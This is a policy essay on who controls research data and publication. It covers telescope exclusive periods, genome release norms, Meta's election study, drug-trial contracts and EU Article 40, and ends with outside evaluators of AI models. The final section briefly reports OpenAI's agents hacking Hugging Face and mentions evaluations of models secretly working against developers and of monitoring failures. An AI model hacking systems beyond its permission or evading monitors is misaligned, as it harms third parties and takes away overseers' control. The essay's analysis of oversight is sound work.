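NASA and the European and Canadian space agencies have so far kept the one-year default for exclusive access to James Webb Space Telescope data. NASA can't shorten it alone, because its 2010 policy requires the other two agencies' consent. *NASA may unlock future James Webb Space Telescope data* (Bartels, 2022) reported that NASA's written agreements with them also specify one year.

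Interest in cutting the exclusive period to zero declined fairly early. The institute polled astronomers in the winter of 2022–23, and by September 2023 Rigby was asking the users' committee only about a cut to six months for small and medium programmes. STScI then appointed an advisory committee to consider reductions "to non-zero values" and ways of preserving credit for the teams behind the proposals. Wright was a member, and the committee's report was due by 1 July 2024.

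In the rules for Cycle 4, published that year, STScI's *JWST Data Rights and Duplications* still mentioned discussions of a shorter period, on which nobody had made a decision. The Cycle 5 rules dropped that remark and kept the one-year period, though slides by EURECA (2025), a group of astronomers, still described the matter as under discussion. Aloisi had told NPR in early 2023 that she expected the telescopes to move to open access and thought it right for science, but one year remains Webb's default in the rules for Cycle 6, whose deadline passed in September 2026.

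### The evidence from Hubble

After Hubble cut its exclusive period from twelve months to six, Aloisi told Bartels that the transition had gone smoothly and that the institute had seen no increase in informal reports of scooping. This is weak evidence about the effect of a shorter period, because astronomers had no formal way to complain, junior scientists may be reluctant to complain to the people who allocate telescope time, and Aloisi favoured shorter periods.

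Levenson and colleagues reported 1,056 Hubble papers in 2023, a record, so the cut didn't ruin the telescope's output. But that count includes papers based on three decades of archived data, and it would probably have been high with a twelve-month period too. It also doesn't measure the papers' quality.

A better test would compare small and medium Hubble programmes from just before and just after the change. It could measure how quickly each team published, how often outsiders published first and how well the results held up. Large programmes would be a useful comparison group if their rules stayed the same. Hill and Stein did something similar for protein structures when they compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded consortia. Neither Wright nor Aloisi cited such a study, so their disagreement about haste rested mainly on experience and predictions.

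### Kepler's 400 withheld stars

NASA once let a team keep data for longer than usual, which led to a dispute over much bigger potential discoveries than an ordinary Webb observation offers. The Kepler telescope, launched in 2009, looked for planets by measuring tiny dips in a star's light as something passed in front of it. By June 2010 the team had 706 candidates. It released 306 and kept the other 400 until February 2011. According to Sky & Telescope's *A Tidal Wave of Exoplanet Candidates*, the team kept the most interesting ones, including all those around bright stars and all those that seemed to be up to about one and a half times Earth's diameter.

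This went beyond the year NASA normally allowed. Jon Morse, then director of its astrophysics division, said launch delays had made the team miss much of a season for follow-up observations, Scientific American reported in 2010. Telescopes on the ground can observe Kepler's field of stars only from spring to early autumn. NASA also argued that the team needed these observations to tell planets from false alarms, such as two stars that orbit each other.

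The argument about the lost season is good, because the team had missed part of the time the rules were meant to give it. The argument about false alarms is weaker, since the 306 released candidates needed checking too. Natalie Batalha, one of the Kepler scientists, admitted that the team could not follow up all of its candidates, which critics saw as a reason to release everything. Scott Gaudi of Ohio State University said the team needed help and would get more science out by being open, according to Popular Science's *Kepler Data Dump Suggests Hundreds Exoplanets, Stirs Controversy* (2010).

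NASA, which granted the extra time, also had a reason to want its own mission's team to find an Earthlike planet first. Discover's *Astronomers Find a Bevy of Exoplanets, Won't Discuss Most Interesting Ones*, citing The New York Times, quotes John Huchra, the Harvard-Smithsonian astronomer who led the advisory committee that approved the arrangement. He said that whoever proved the existence of an Earthlike planet around an Earthlike star would win prizes, and that it would also be "glory for NASA".

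The team released the withheld data in February 2011, as promised. But a few months later, when Kepler had been in space for 26 months, the public data on planets still covered only the first four months of observations. Sky & Telescope's *Kepler's Exoplanets* reports that the audience groaned when the lead scientist, William Borucki, said the next release would come in June 2012. An end date for one batch of data evidently doesn't guarantee that the next batch will come out promptly.

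### Genome data: release first, reserve the paper

Genome scientists faced a different problem. The centres in the Human Genome Project, a public international effort to read all of human DNA, produced long stretches of sequence every day for years. No single stretch was much of a discovery, but a laboratory hunting for a disease gene could use one immediately and would have lost years by waiting for the finished genome.

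In 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to release their sequences before publication, which was very unusual at the time. The centres would automatically post any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases (the letters of DNA), preferably within 24 hours. They would also publish finished, annotated sequences immediately and aim to put the whole genome in the public domain. Quick release let each centre see what the others had done and made it harder for anyone to patent the raw sequence.

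Under the rule, a centre could spend years sequencing an organism, post the results every night and still have outsiders publish the first paper on the whole genome. So sequencing centres began to attach conditions to their data. Outsiders could typically publish on particular genes or regions, with an acknowledgment, but had to let the centres be first to publish analyses of whole chromosomes or the entire genome.

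In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity that had paid for a large part of the human sequence, held a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, on the responsibilities of funders, data producers and users. The participants reaffirmed rapid data release and extended it to other "community resource projects", which set out to create data for everyone to use. They agreed that funders should support these projects properly. Producers should publish a description of their plans at the start, so that others could cite it and know which analyses to leave to the producers. Users should cite the source and respect the producers' interest in publishing the first full account.

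The Fort Lauderdale agreement had no penalties and no deadline. It accepted some bad behavior by users as a tradeoff for quick release. The lack of a deadline was probably the worse defect, since a producer who never finished the big paper could in principle reserve the right to publish it forever.

In a statement published in *Nature*, a 2009 workshop in Toronto encouraged early release for other kinds of large biological dataset, including those on proteins. The workshop asked producers to say in a citable document what they planned to analyse and when. It recommended that any protection cover only the overall analysis and, ideally, expire within a year. It also gave a role to journal editors, who can check whether a submitted paper includes an analysis that the producers have reserved.

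### Publication moratoria and why they ended

By then American funders had begun to write fixed periods into their policies. A **publication moratorium** lets outsiders download and analyse the data but not publish their analyses until a certain date.

ENCODE, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, gave its data producers nine months from the release of each dataset to publish first. The website that distributed the data showed the date each restriction ended. NIH chose a longer period for genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of thousands of people to find variants linked to a disease. Under a policy that took effect in January 2008, investigators deposited their data in an NIH database and had up to twelve months in which only they could publish. Because the data came from patients, outsiders had to apply for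 access and sign an agreement that included the restriction.

Even a signed agreement didn't prevent breaches. In 2009 a group at Yale published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that linked a gene to substance dependence, using data from the NIH database before the data's twelve-month moratorium had ended. The group retracted the paper within weeks and published the finding in another journal in 2011. The retraction enforced the moratorium, but it also removed a result from the literature because of its publication date, which doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the result is true.

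Moratoria are also awkward to follow. A geneticist who pools thirty datasets has to check when each moratorium ends and wait for the last one to expire. She can spend months on an analysis and then find that she isn't yet allowed to present it at a conference.

Both moratoria have ended. ENCODE's later policy lets outsiders publish on any of its data without restriction and gives its own producers no grace period. NIH replaced its 2008 policy with a broader one on genomic data, which took effect in January 2015 and dropped the moratorium. For human data, NIH can instead hold a deposit for up to six months, or until a journal accepts the first paper if that happens sooner, before opening it to other approved researchers. After that, anyone with access may publish. NIH thus replaced a year in which others could see the data but not publish on it with a shorter period in which they cannot see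 it, much like Hubble's.

If NASA had ended Webb's exclusive year outright, astronomers would have moved in the opposite direction, from a fixed period to norms for using the data. Aloisi hoped that astronomers would learn not to repeat the science a proposal team had planned. She and Wright both floated a rule that outsiders offer that team co-authorship, and Wright also suggested that papers cite the original proposal. These ideas closely resemble the Fort Lauderdale agreement, which genome funders had already tried. The funders later found fixed dates necessary, then gave up the dates as well.

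### What each way requires

A closed period needs an archive controlled by someone outside the research team. STScI holds the Webb data from the moment they reach the ground, so the files open when the year ends without any action by the astronomer. When observations were kept on glass plates, colleagues could only ask the astronomer for access. The archive also needs an official who will refuse most extensions, and Kepler shows that this is harder when the official's own agency hopes to share credit for the discoveries.

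An exclusive window also requires knowing who deserves the head start. This is simple for the Webb telescope, because the proposal names the team and describes the idea. A genome centre can likewise point to the sequences it produced. The claim to a head start is weaker when a dataset has hundreds of contributors or is a by-product of other work.

Reserved first publication demands much more of other scientists, who have to know which analysis the producers have claimed and care what the producers think of them. It also requires journals or funders willing to act when someone ignores the claim. A few sequencing centres that relied on the same funders could manage this in the 1990s. It became harder once thousands of laboratories could download the data, because many of them would never need a favour from the producers. Wright sees the same weakness in astronomy, where only a loose culture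 of shaming discourages people from scooping a team with its own data. He adds that such shaming works against the purpose of an open archive, which is to encourage everyone to use it.

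## Company-held data: researchers admitted by the firm they study

A company that holds data about its own product has a strong interest in what researchers find. It usually picks the researchers and decides which records they see, and it can change the product while they are studying it. The Space Telescope Science Institute, by contrast, has no stake in whether a distant planet has water, so astronomers can trust it to hold their data and release them on schedule. AI developers have much the same control over evaluations of their models as other companies have over their data, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Social media companies and drug makers have been admitting outside researchers for longer than AI developers have, and the European Union has recently tried to take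 the choice of researchers away from companies.

### The 2020 election study

In the spring of 2020, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) approached Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, both professors, about studying how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Stroud and Tucker then chose fifteen more academics.

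The team also had an official observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He sat through about 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people and read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents. He described what he saw to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He noted that the academics already had ties to Social Science One, an earlier scheme for sharing Facebook data with universities. Meta had therefore arguably vetted the fifteen already, although it didn't pick them.

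Meta paid for the study, but the outside academics took no money from the company. The lead academic authors made the final decisions on the analysis and the text. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a proposed design only if the design was illegal, threatened users' privacy or was infeasible, and it could not censor findings.

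Meta's veto over designs still mattered, because a company that decides what its engineers can build has wide latitude to call a design infeasible. Some academics wanted to invent new Facebook features and test whether these reduced polarisation or helped people believe true things. Meta refused, Wagner said, so the team tested simpler changes, such as a feed in date order.

Meta's researchers handled the records of individual users. The academics could read the code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's staff ran it, but they never had the raw data on their own computers. They received platform-wide data only as totals. Other academics have obtained raw data by becoming temporary employees of a social media company, but this team declined because it wanted no financial tie to Meta. It therefore gave up a way to check the data for itself.

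The team relied heavily on **pre-registration**, which means filing a dated plan of the analysis before seeing the data. This keeps both the researchers and the company from quietly switching to a different measure when the first one produces an unwelcome result. Meta and the academics published the plans when the papers appeared, so readers could compare each paper with its plan.

In one of the experiments, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), the team reduced the number of posts that some volunteers saw from friends, pages and groups sharing their politics. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, such posts made up 36 percent of what these volunteers saw, compared with 54 percent in the control group. The team measured eight attitudes specified in advance, including hostility to the other party, and found no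 measurable change in any of them. The experiment covered 23,377 people, enough to rule out all but small effects.

### Two and a half years to the first papers

Columbia Journalism Review reported that the team had planned to release its findings in the summer of 2021. The first four papers came out on 27 July 2023, two years and seven months after the experiments ended. The lead researchers said sorting the data had taken much longer than they expected. The riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 also led them to add another round of surveys.

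Until then the team had something close to an exclusive window with no end date, because nobody else could analyse the experiments. Under the team's own embargo, the academics did not present findings at conferences, and Meta's executives were not supposed to see any until a few weeks before publication. After the first papers appeared, the team relaxed the embargo. A lead author could present unpublished results once Meta had checked the slides for privacy problems, and in exchange Meta's researchers could show results to colleagues.

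Other papers took longer. One, on an experiment that removed political advertisements from people's feeds, came out on 2 March 2026, more than five years after the election it studied. Wagner thought even the 2023 papers came too late to bring about major platform changes before the 2024 election.

### "Independence by permission"

Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that other universities and companies should not copy the arrangement. He called it "independence by permission" because the academics were independent only in the ways Meta allowed.

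His most telling example concerns data about who follows whom. The academics leading one of the papers asked Meta for these records, and Meta said no. After the journal *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics remarked that such data would have been useful. A Meta researcher replied that they could have provided some, since another group in the same project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. An outsider who doesn't know which records exist will struggle to ask a precise question. (On methods, by contrast, Wagner saw Meta's staff offer help freely.)

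Meta also influenced which results the public heard first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they privately expected to show the smallest effects. The recommendation can be explained innocently, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to it. A broader paper on how information moved through Facebook had to wait, even though its lead author was an assistant professor who needed it for tenure. Much of the first press coverage suggested that Facebook was not to blame for America's political divisions.

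Meta encouraged that reading. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner thought the journal was right. Hardly anyone had argued that social media alone was the cause. It is also hard to reduce polarisation in three months in the middle of a bitter campaign, whatever people see on social media. The academics had full control over the text of their papers but could not stop Meta from describing the findings in its own way. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, and held it back only after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly.

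### The feed that changed during the experiment

Another of the four papers, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton, compared Facebook's normal, algorithm-ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Users with the chronological feed saw 68.8 percent more content from untrustworthy sources. The algorithmic feed therefore contained about 41 percent less of it, which seemed to show that Facebook's algorithm was good at filtering out bad information.

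But the algorithm had changed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, which it called "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The paper on the experiment did not report these changes, although they altered the control group's feed. In separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

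If the changes cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24 percent throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the algorithmic feed would have contained about 78 percent (0.59/0.76) as much untrustworthy content as the chronological one. The gap would have been 22 percent instead of 41. The real distortion was probably smaller, because the 24 percent drop began around election day, when the experiment had already run for about six weeks. The calculation is also rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently.

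Jackson (2024) describes some of the changes and their dates in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that he helped write, but the memo covers only twelve of the 63. Facebook withdrew some in late November or early December and brought them back after the Capitol riot, so users in the control group had several different feeds over the three months. The committee investigating the riot received a full list with dates but did not publish it.

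Guess and his co-authors replied that their results were relative to the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and that readers should not apply them to other periods. The original paper included a similar caution, and they stood by its main conclusions. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the emergency measures. Wagner recalled that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the team had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, decided that the paper needed no correction but published an editorial alongside the letter so that people citing the paper would know of the concern.

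The researchers' reply is fair, but it makes the finding much less useful, since most people want to know what Facebook's algorithm does in an ordinary month. Nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and limiting lies about an election is a good enough reason for them. But pre-registration committed the researchers to a plan while leaving Facebook's engineers free to change the algorithm being studied. Requiring the company to give the researchers a dated log of major changes would have taken little effort and settled most of the argument.

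Meta also cut short the advertising experiment reported in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues had planned to continue it into December, but it ended after six weeks because Meta unexpectedly stopped showing political ads after 3 November.

### What outsiders can check

The University of Michigan opened the project's data to other researchers through its Social Media Archive on the day the first papers appeared, according to ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study* (2023). Applicants must get approval from a university ethics board and have the university sign an agreement, and their projects must concern elections or test the original findings. Approved researchers work inside a secure remote system. Nyhan and colleagues say the archive's staff answer applications within two to four weeks.

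These limits follow from promises to the volunteers about how researchers would use their data. Meta gave $1.3 million towards building the archive, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M pairs with Meta to build social media data archive*. The archive's staff decide which researchers get access, which is better than researchers having to ask Meta.

The most important check on the study, however, came from Bagchi and colleagues, who used a different Facebook dataset that recorded how often people viewed particular web links. It covered the experiment and the months before and after it, so they could see the feed change. They too depended on an agreement with Meta, though the company neither funded nor reviewed their work. When they wrote, Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022.

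According to the advocacy group Free Press, a Meta spokesperson told *WIRED* that the company did not plan to allow similar research on the 2024 election.

### Drug trials and the sponsor's review

Drug companies pay for many clinical trials that doctors at universities and hospitals carry out. The company, known as the sponsor, usually writes the protocol (the detailed plan of the trial) and often owns the data. A contract governs what the doctors may publish.

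These contracts commonly give the sponsor 30 to 60 days to read a manuscript before the authors submit it. The sponsor can ask them to remove confidential information, and can usually demand a further delay, often another 60 or 90 days, to file a patent application. A sponsor with only these rights cannot block publication and can delay it by a few months at most.

When a trial runs at many hospitals, another clause often causes a longer wait. No hospital may publish its own results until a joint paper on the whole trial appears or a set period passes, typically 12 to 18 months after the trial ends. The clause has a good scientific reason, because results from the few patients at one hospital could easily be misleading. It works much like the genome projects' reserved right to publish first, with the important difference that the sponsor often analyses the data and helps write the joint paper.

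Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert surveyed the contract offices of 107 American medical schools for *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005). More than 85 percent would refuse to let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it. But half would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, 24 percent would let it insert its own statistical analyses, and 41 percent would let it forbid the researchers to share the data with outsiders after the trial ended.

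Trial protocols give a less reassuring picture than contract offices do. For *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006), Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues read 44 protocols for company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995. In half of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published papers mentioned these restrictions. For *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016), Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues examined 647 trial protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of the 456 that mentioned an agreement on publication, 393 let the company review manuscripts or block them. Because that figure combines the harmless right to review with the dangerous right to block, it doesn't show how many companies had a veto.

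Companies have used such powers to suppress results. In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. She found that the drugs were equivalent, but her contract forbade her to publish without the company's written consent. The medical journal *JAMA* accepted her paper and planned to print it in January 1995, but the company threatened to sue, and she withdrew it. The paper appeared in 1997, after patients and insurers had spent years paying extra for the brand.

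A sponsor can also interfere by withholding data. James Kahn and colleagues tested Remune, an experimental HIV treatment, and found no benefit. When they refused to include the manufacturer's own analysis in their paper, the company withheld some of the final data. They published without the missing data in 2000, and the company sought millions of dollars from them in arbitration.

Outside checks can take many years. In 2001 a paper on Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, reported that the drug was effective and generally well tolerated. Doctors could rely on that paper for fourteen years before *Restoring Study 329* (2015), a reanalysis by Joanna Le Noury and colleagues, found that the drug was no better than a placebo and caused more harm. The researchers had to read the patients' records through a remote system owned by the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline.

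Journals and governments have since reduced the sponsor's control over timing. Leading medical journals have required public registration of trials since 2005, so a company can no longer hide that a trial took place. A US law passed in 2007 requires many trials to post their main results in a public database within a year of finishing data collection for their main outcome, whether or not a paper exists. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41 percent of the trials due to report had done so on time. Companies did better than universities, which suggests that both neglect and commercial interest delay results.

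### Article 40: a regulator chooses

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, researchers can legally request non-public data that a company would prefer to keep private. The article covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request the data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children's health, or to assess what a platform does about them.

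Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based makes the final decision on who qualifies, and the platform has no say. Most large platforms are based in Ireland, so much of the work falls to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, as *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* notes. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they can keep the data secure.

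The researcher must also show that the data she requests, and how long she wants them, are necessary for her research and proportionate to its purpose. If she wants to know whether a video app recommends extreme diets to teenagers, she could probably justify a sample of anonymised recommendation histories from teenage accounts over a few months. She would have a much harder time justifying every user's private messages, because she could answer her question without them. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán also tells researchers to consider first whether publicly accessible data would do, which platforms must provide under a separate and simpler part of Article 40.

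In July 2025 the European Commission adopted a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that supplement the law. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal "reasoned request". The act also sets the technical and legal arrangements for access, Agence Europe reported in *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. A public summary of each request lets other researchers see what data a team has asked for.

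The platform then has 15 days to object, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that handing them over would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case it must propose an alternative, such as a different dataset that would still answer the question or a more secure way of working. The coordinator decides within another 15 days. A platform that disagrees can ask for mediation.

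Researchers must promise to make their results available free of charge within a "reasonable period" after finishing. Article 40 does not entitle the platform to read the manuscript first, and it does not protect the researchers from competitors, since a second team can apply for the same data. The deadline is rather weak, because a team could take years to publish, as happened with the Meta study, without clearly breaking the rule.

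### A slow start

Researchers could apply from 29 October 2025, and the coordinators started assessing the first applications that day, according to Medienrat (2025), the media regulator of Belgium's German-speaking community. Eighty working days from then ended around late February 2026. On 19 May, nearly seven months after the system opened, the Commission and a group of coordinators met the platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

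Some of this is normal for a new procedure that involves 27 countries and some very large companies, and researchers had warned of worse. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by a group with direct experience of the policy discussions, found that significant barriers remained even after the delegated act. Platforms had to provide access to publicly accessible data earlier, and *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* lists inconsistent application forms, poor-quality data and stalled requests in the first year. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

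A platform that ignores a reasoned request risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. This is the clearest difference from the American case, where Meta broke no law and paid no penalty when it declined to repeat its election study in 2024.

### Who chooses, who delays and who checks

| | Meta's 2020 election study | Company-funded drug trials | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
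| Who chooses the researchers | Meta approached two professors, who chose fifteen others | The sponsor | A national regulator |
| Who can delay | Meta and the academics together, with no deadline | The sponsor, commonly for 30 to 60 days, and longer for patents or a joint paper | The regulator and the platform, before access; the researchers, after it |
| Who can check afterwards | Researchers whom the archive approves | Often only those whom the sponsor or a drug regulator lets see the records | Researchers who pass the same vetting |

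When a company can delay research matters as much as how long the delay lasts. A platform disputing a reasoned request doesn't yet know what the researchers will find, so it can only object to the question. A drug company reviewing a manuscript knows the findings and how much they could cost it in sales. A sixty-day review gives it time to prepare a rebuttal or a legal threat, so a right to comment needs a deadline, and researchers need their own copy of the data before the review begins. The Meta team tried to limit this problem by keeping the findings from the company's executives until shortly before publication, although Meta's own researchers had seen the results throughout.

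## What outside evaluators of AI are allowed to publish

Drug companies commonly get a fixed period to review a trial manuscript, but AI developers have had the stronger power to approve what outside testers of their models publish, with no visible deadline. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to submit any publication for the company's written approval. Results also tended to appear alongside the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it reported outside findings where relevant in its system cards, the testing documents a developer publishes when it launches a model. Several evaluators also published their own longer reports after OpenAI had checked them for confidentiality and accuracy.

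### Approval

OpenAI's excerpts show how a confidentiality clause can work as an approval right. In one, the company's confidential information includes the outputs of its non-public models and anything an evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date.

Suppose an evaluator devises a test, runs it on an unreleased OpenAI model and finds that the model can break into a common type of server. Her finding is OpenAI's confidential information until the company releases the model, and even then she needs written approval for her paper. If she also tested a version without safeguards, which OpenAI never releases, that result stays confidential. Under another excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. A third makes the agreement's terms confidential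 too, so an evaluator who signed it could not tell her readers what the restrictions were.

In practice, this embargo lifts when the developer launches the model. It does limited harm when the model is about to go on sale, since the public can't use it yet, and it keeps details from competitors. It works badly when the company keeps the model for its own staff, because the embargo never lifts. A company might also keep a model in-house because the tests went badly.

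When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the resulting post. They kept to an informal understanding, which METR could not have enforced, that they would look only for secrets, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. METR was also free to publish anything based on information that had since become public. But it told readers about OpenAI's right to block conclusions and warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

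The terms came under pressure after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand.

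The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take trade secrets to rivals. This is plausible because few organisations can do the work, and the same ones serve several developers. METR, for example, has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The negotiators therefore discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But staff are less likely to speak frankly in front of a minder, and a ban on overlapping work would shrink an already small pool of evaluators and make it harder to compare developers.

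Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply rules out significant control, because Anthropic objected only to a description of all its discussions, and OpenAI could still want to remove much of a report without seeking to approve the full text.

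On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which Reuters described as follows.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Approval needed to publish? | Redactions | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation, as Anthropic decides | Yes | Anthropic can settle them when it approves the report | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No | Limited categories, which the evaluator can dispute in public | Nobody named in October |
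| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff see | No | As in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on terms that are still at an early stage. Clubic's French article on the announcement, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, describes the lower tiers as probation for new partners, who stay there until Anthropic has seen that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the job.

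It is sensible to limit what a new evaluator sees during probation, but there is less reason to require approval of what she writes. If Anthropic is worried about a leak, it can redact the secret and leave the rest of the report. If it is worried about a mistake, it can comment on the draft or publish a reply. Approval also lets it stop a report that is both accurate and safe to publish. The best defence of approval concerns biology, SecureBio's subject. The bare fact that a model can help with a particular step might be useful to an attacker, so a company may not be able to list the dangerous details in advance. That would justify a broad redaction right for biology, but it doesn't explain why approval applies to everyone in the first tier. So far, Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control holds only above that tier.

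### Redaction

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without approval, and Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance. CNA gives customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. METR mostly can't see such material, so readers should lose little from the redactions. Architecture details are the most likely exception. According to Clubic, Anthropic fears that these could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them, after an internal sign-off, when the stakes justify it.

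But the categories seem to reach further than these examples suggest, judging by how much of METR's best evidence Anthropic removed from the October assessment. Even a short list of categories can cover most of the evidence that matters for measuring how fast a company's models are improving.

When METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing text. This gives the company a reason to redact sparingly, but readers can't judge METR's complaint without seeing what was removed. When a social media platform objects to a researcher's request for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator decides, but nobody has that role in a voluntary arrangement between METR and Anthropic.

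Evaluators may also be reluctant to use a right to object publicly if they need access again. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it had therefore set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside.

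On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The agreements differ in subject, length and terms. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes both OpenAI's announcement and Apollo's account of what it agreed to.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
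| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Not stated | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not stated | Lessons as the work proceeds; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

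Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms improve on those of a pilot that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, ran at OpenAI in July and August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups gave OpenAI a full internal report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

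Under the definition in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, everything an evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model is confidential. If the November agreements use the same definition, OpenAI's right to redact confidential information would cover nearly all of Apollo's findings about such models. Apollo's main protection would then be OpenAI's promise not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce, because OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead.

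Under an unusual rule, Apollo also can't publish a claim it hears in conversation unless it establishes the fact independently or obtains a formal attestation, a statement in which OpenAI confirms it. If an engineer says a monitoring tool was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could check the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

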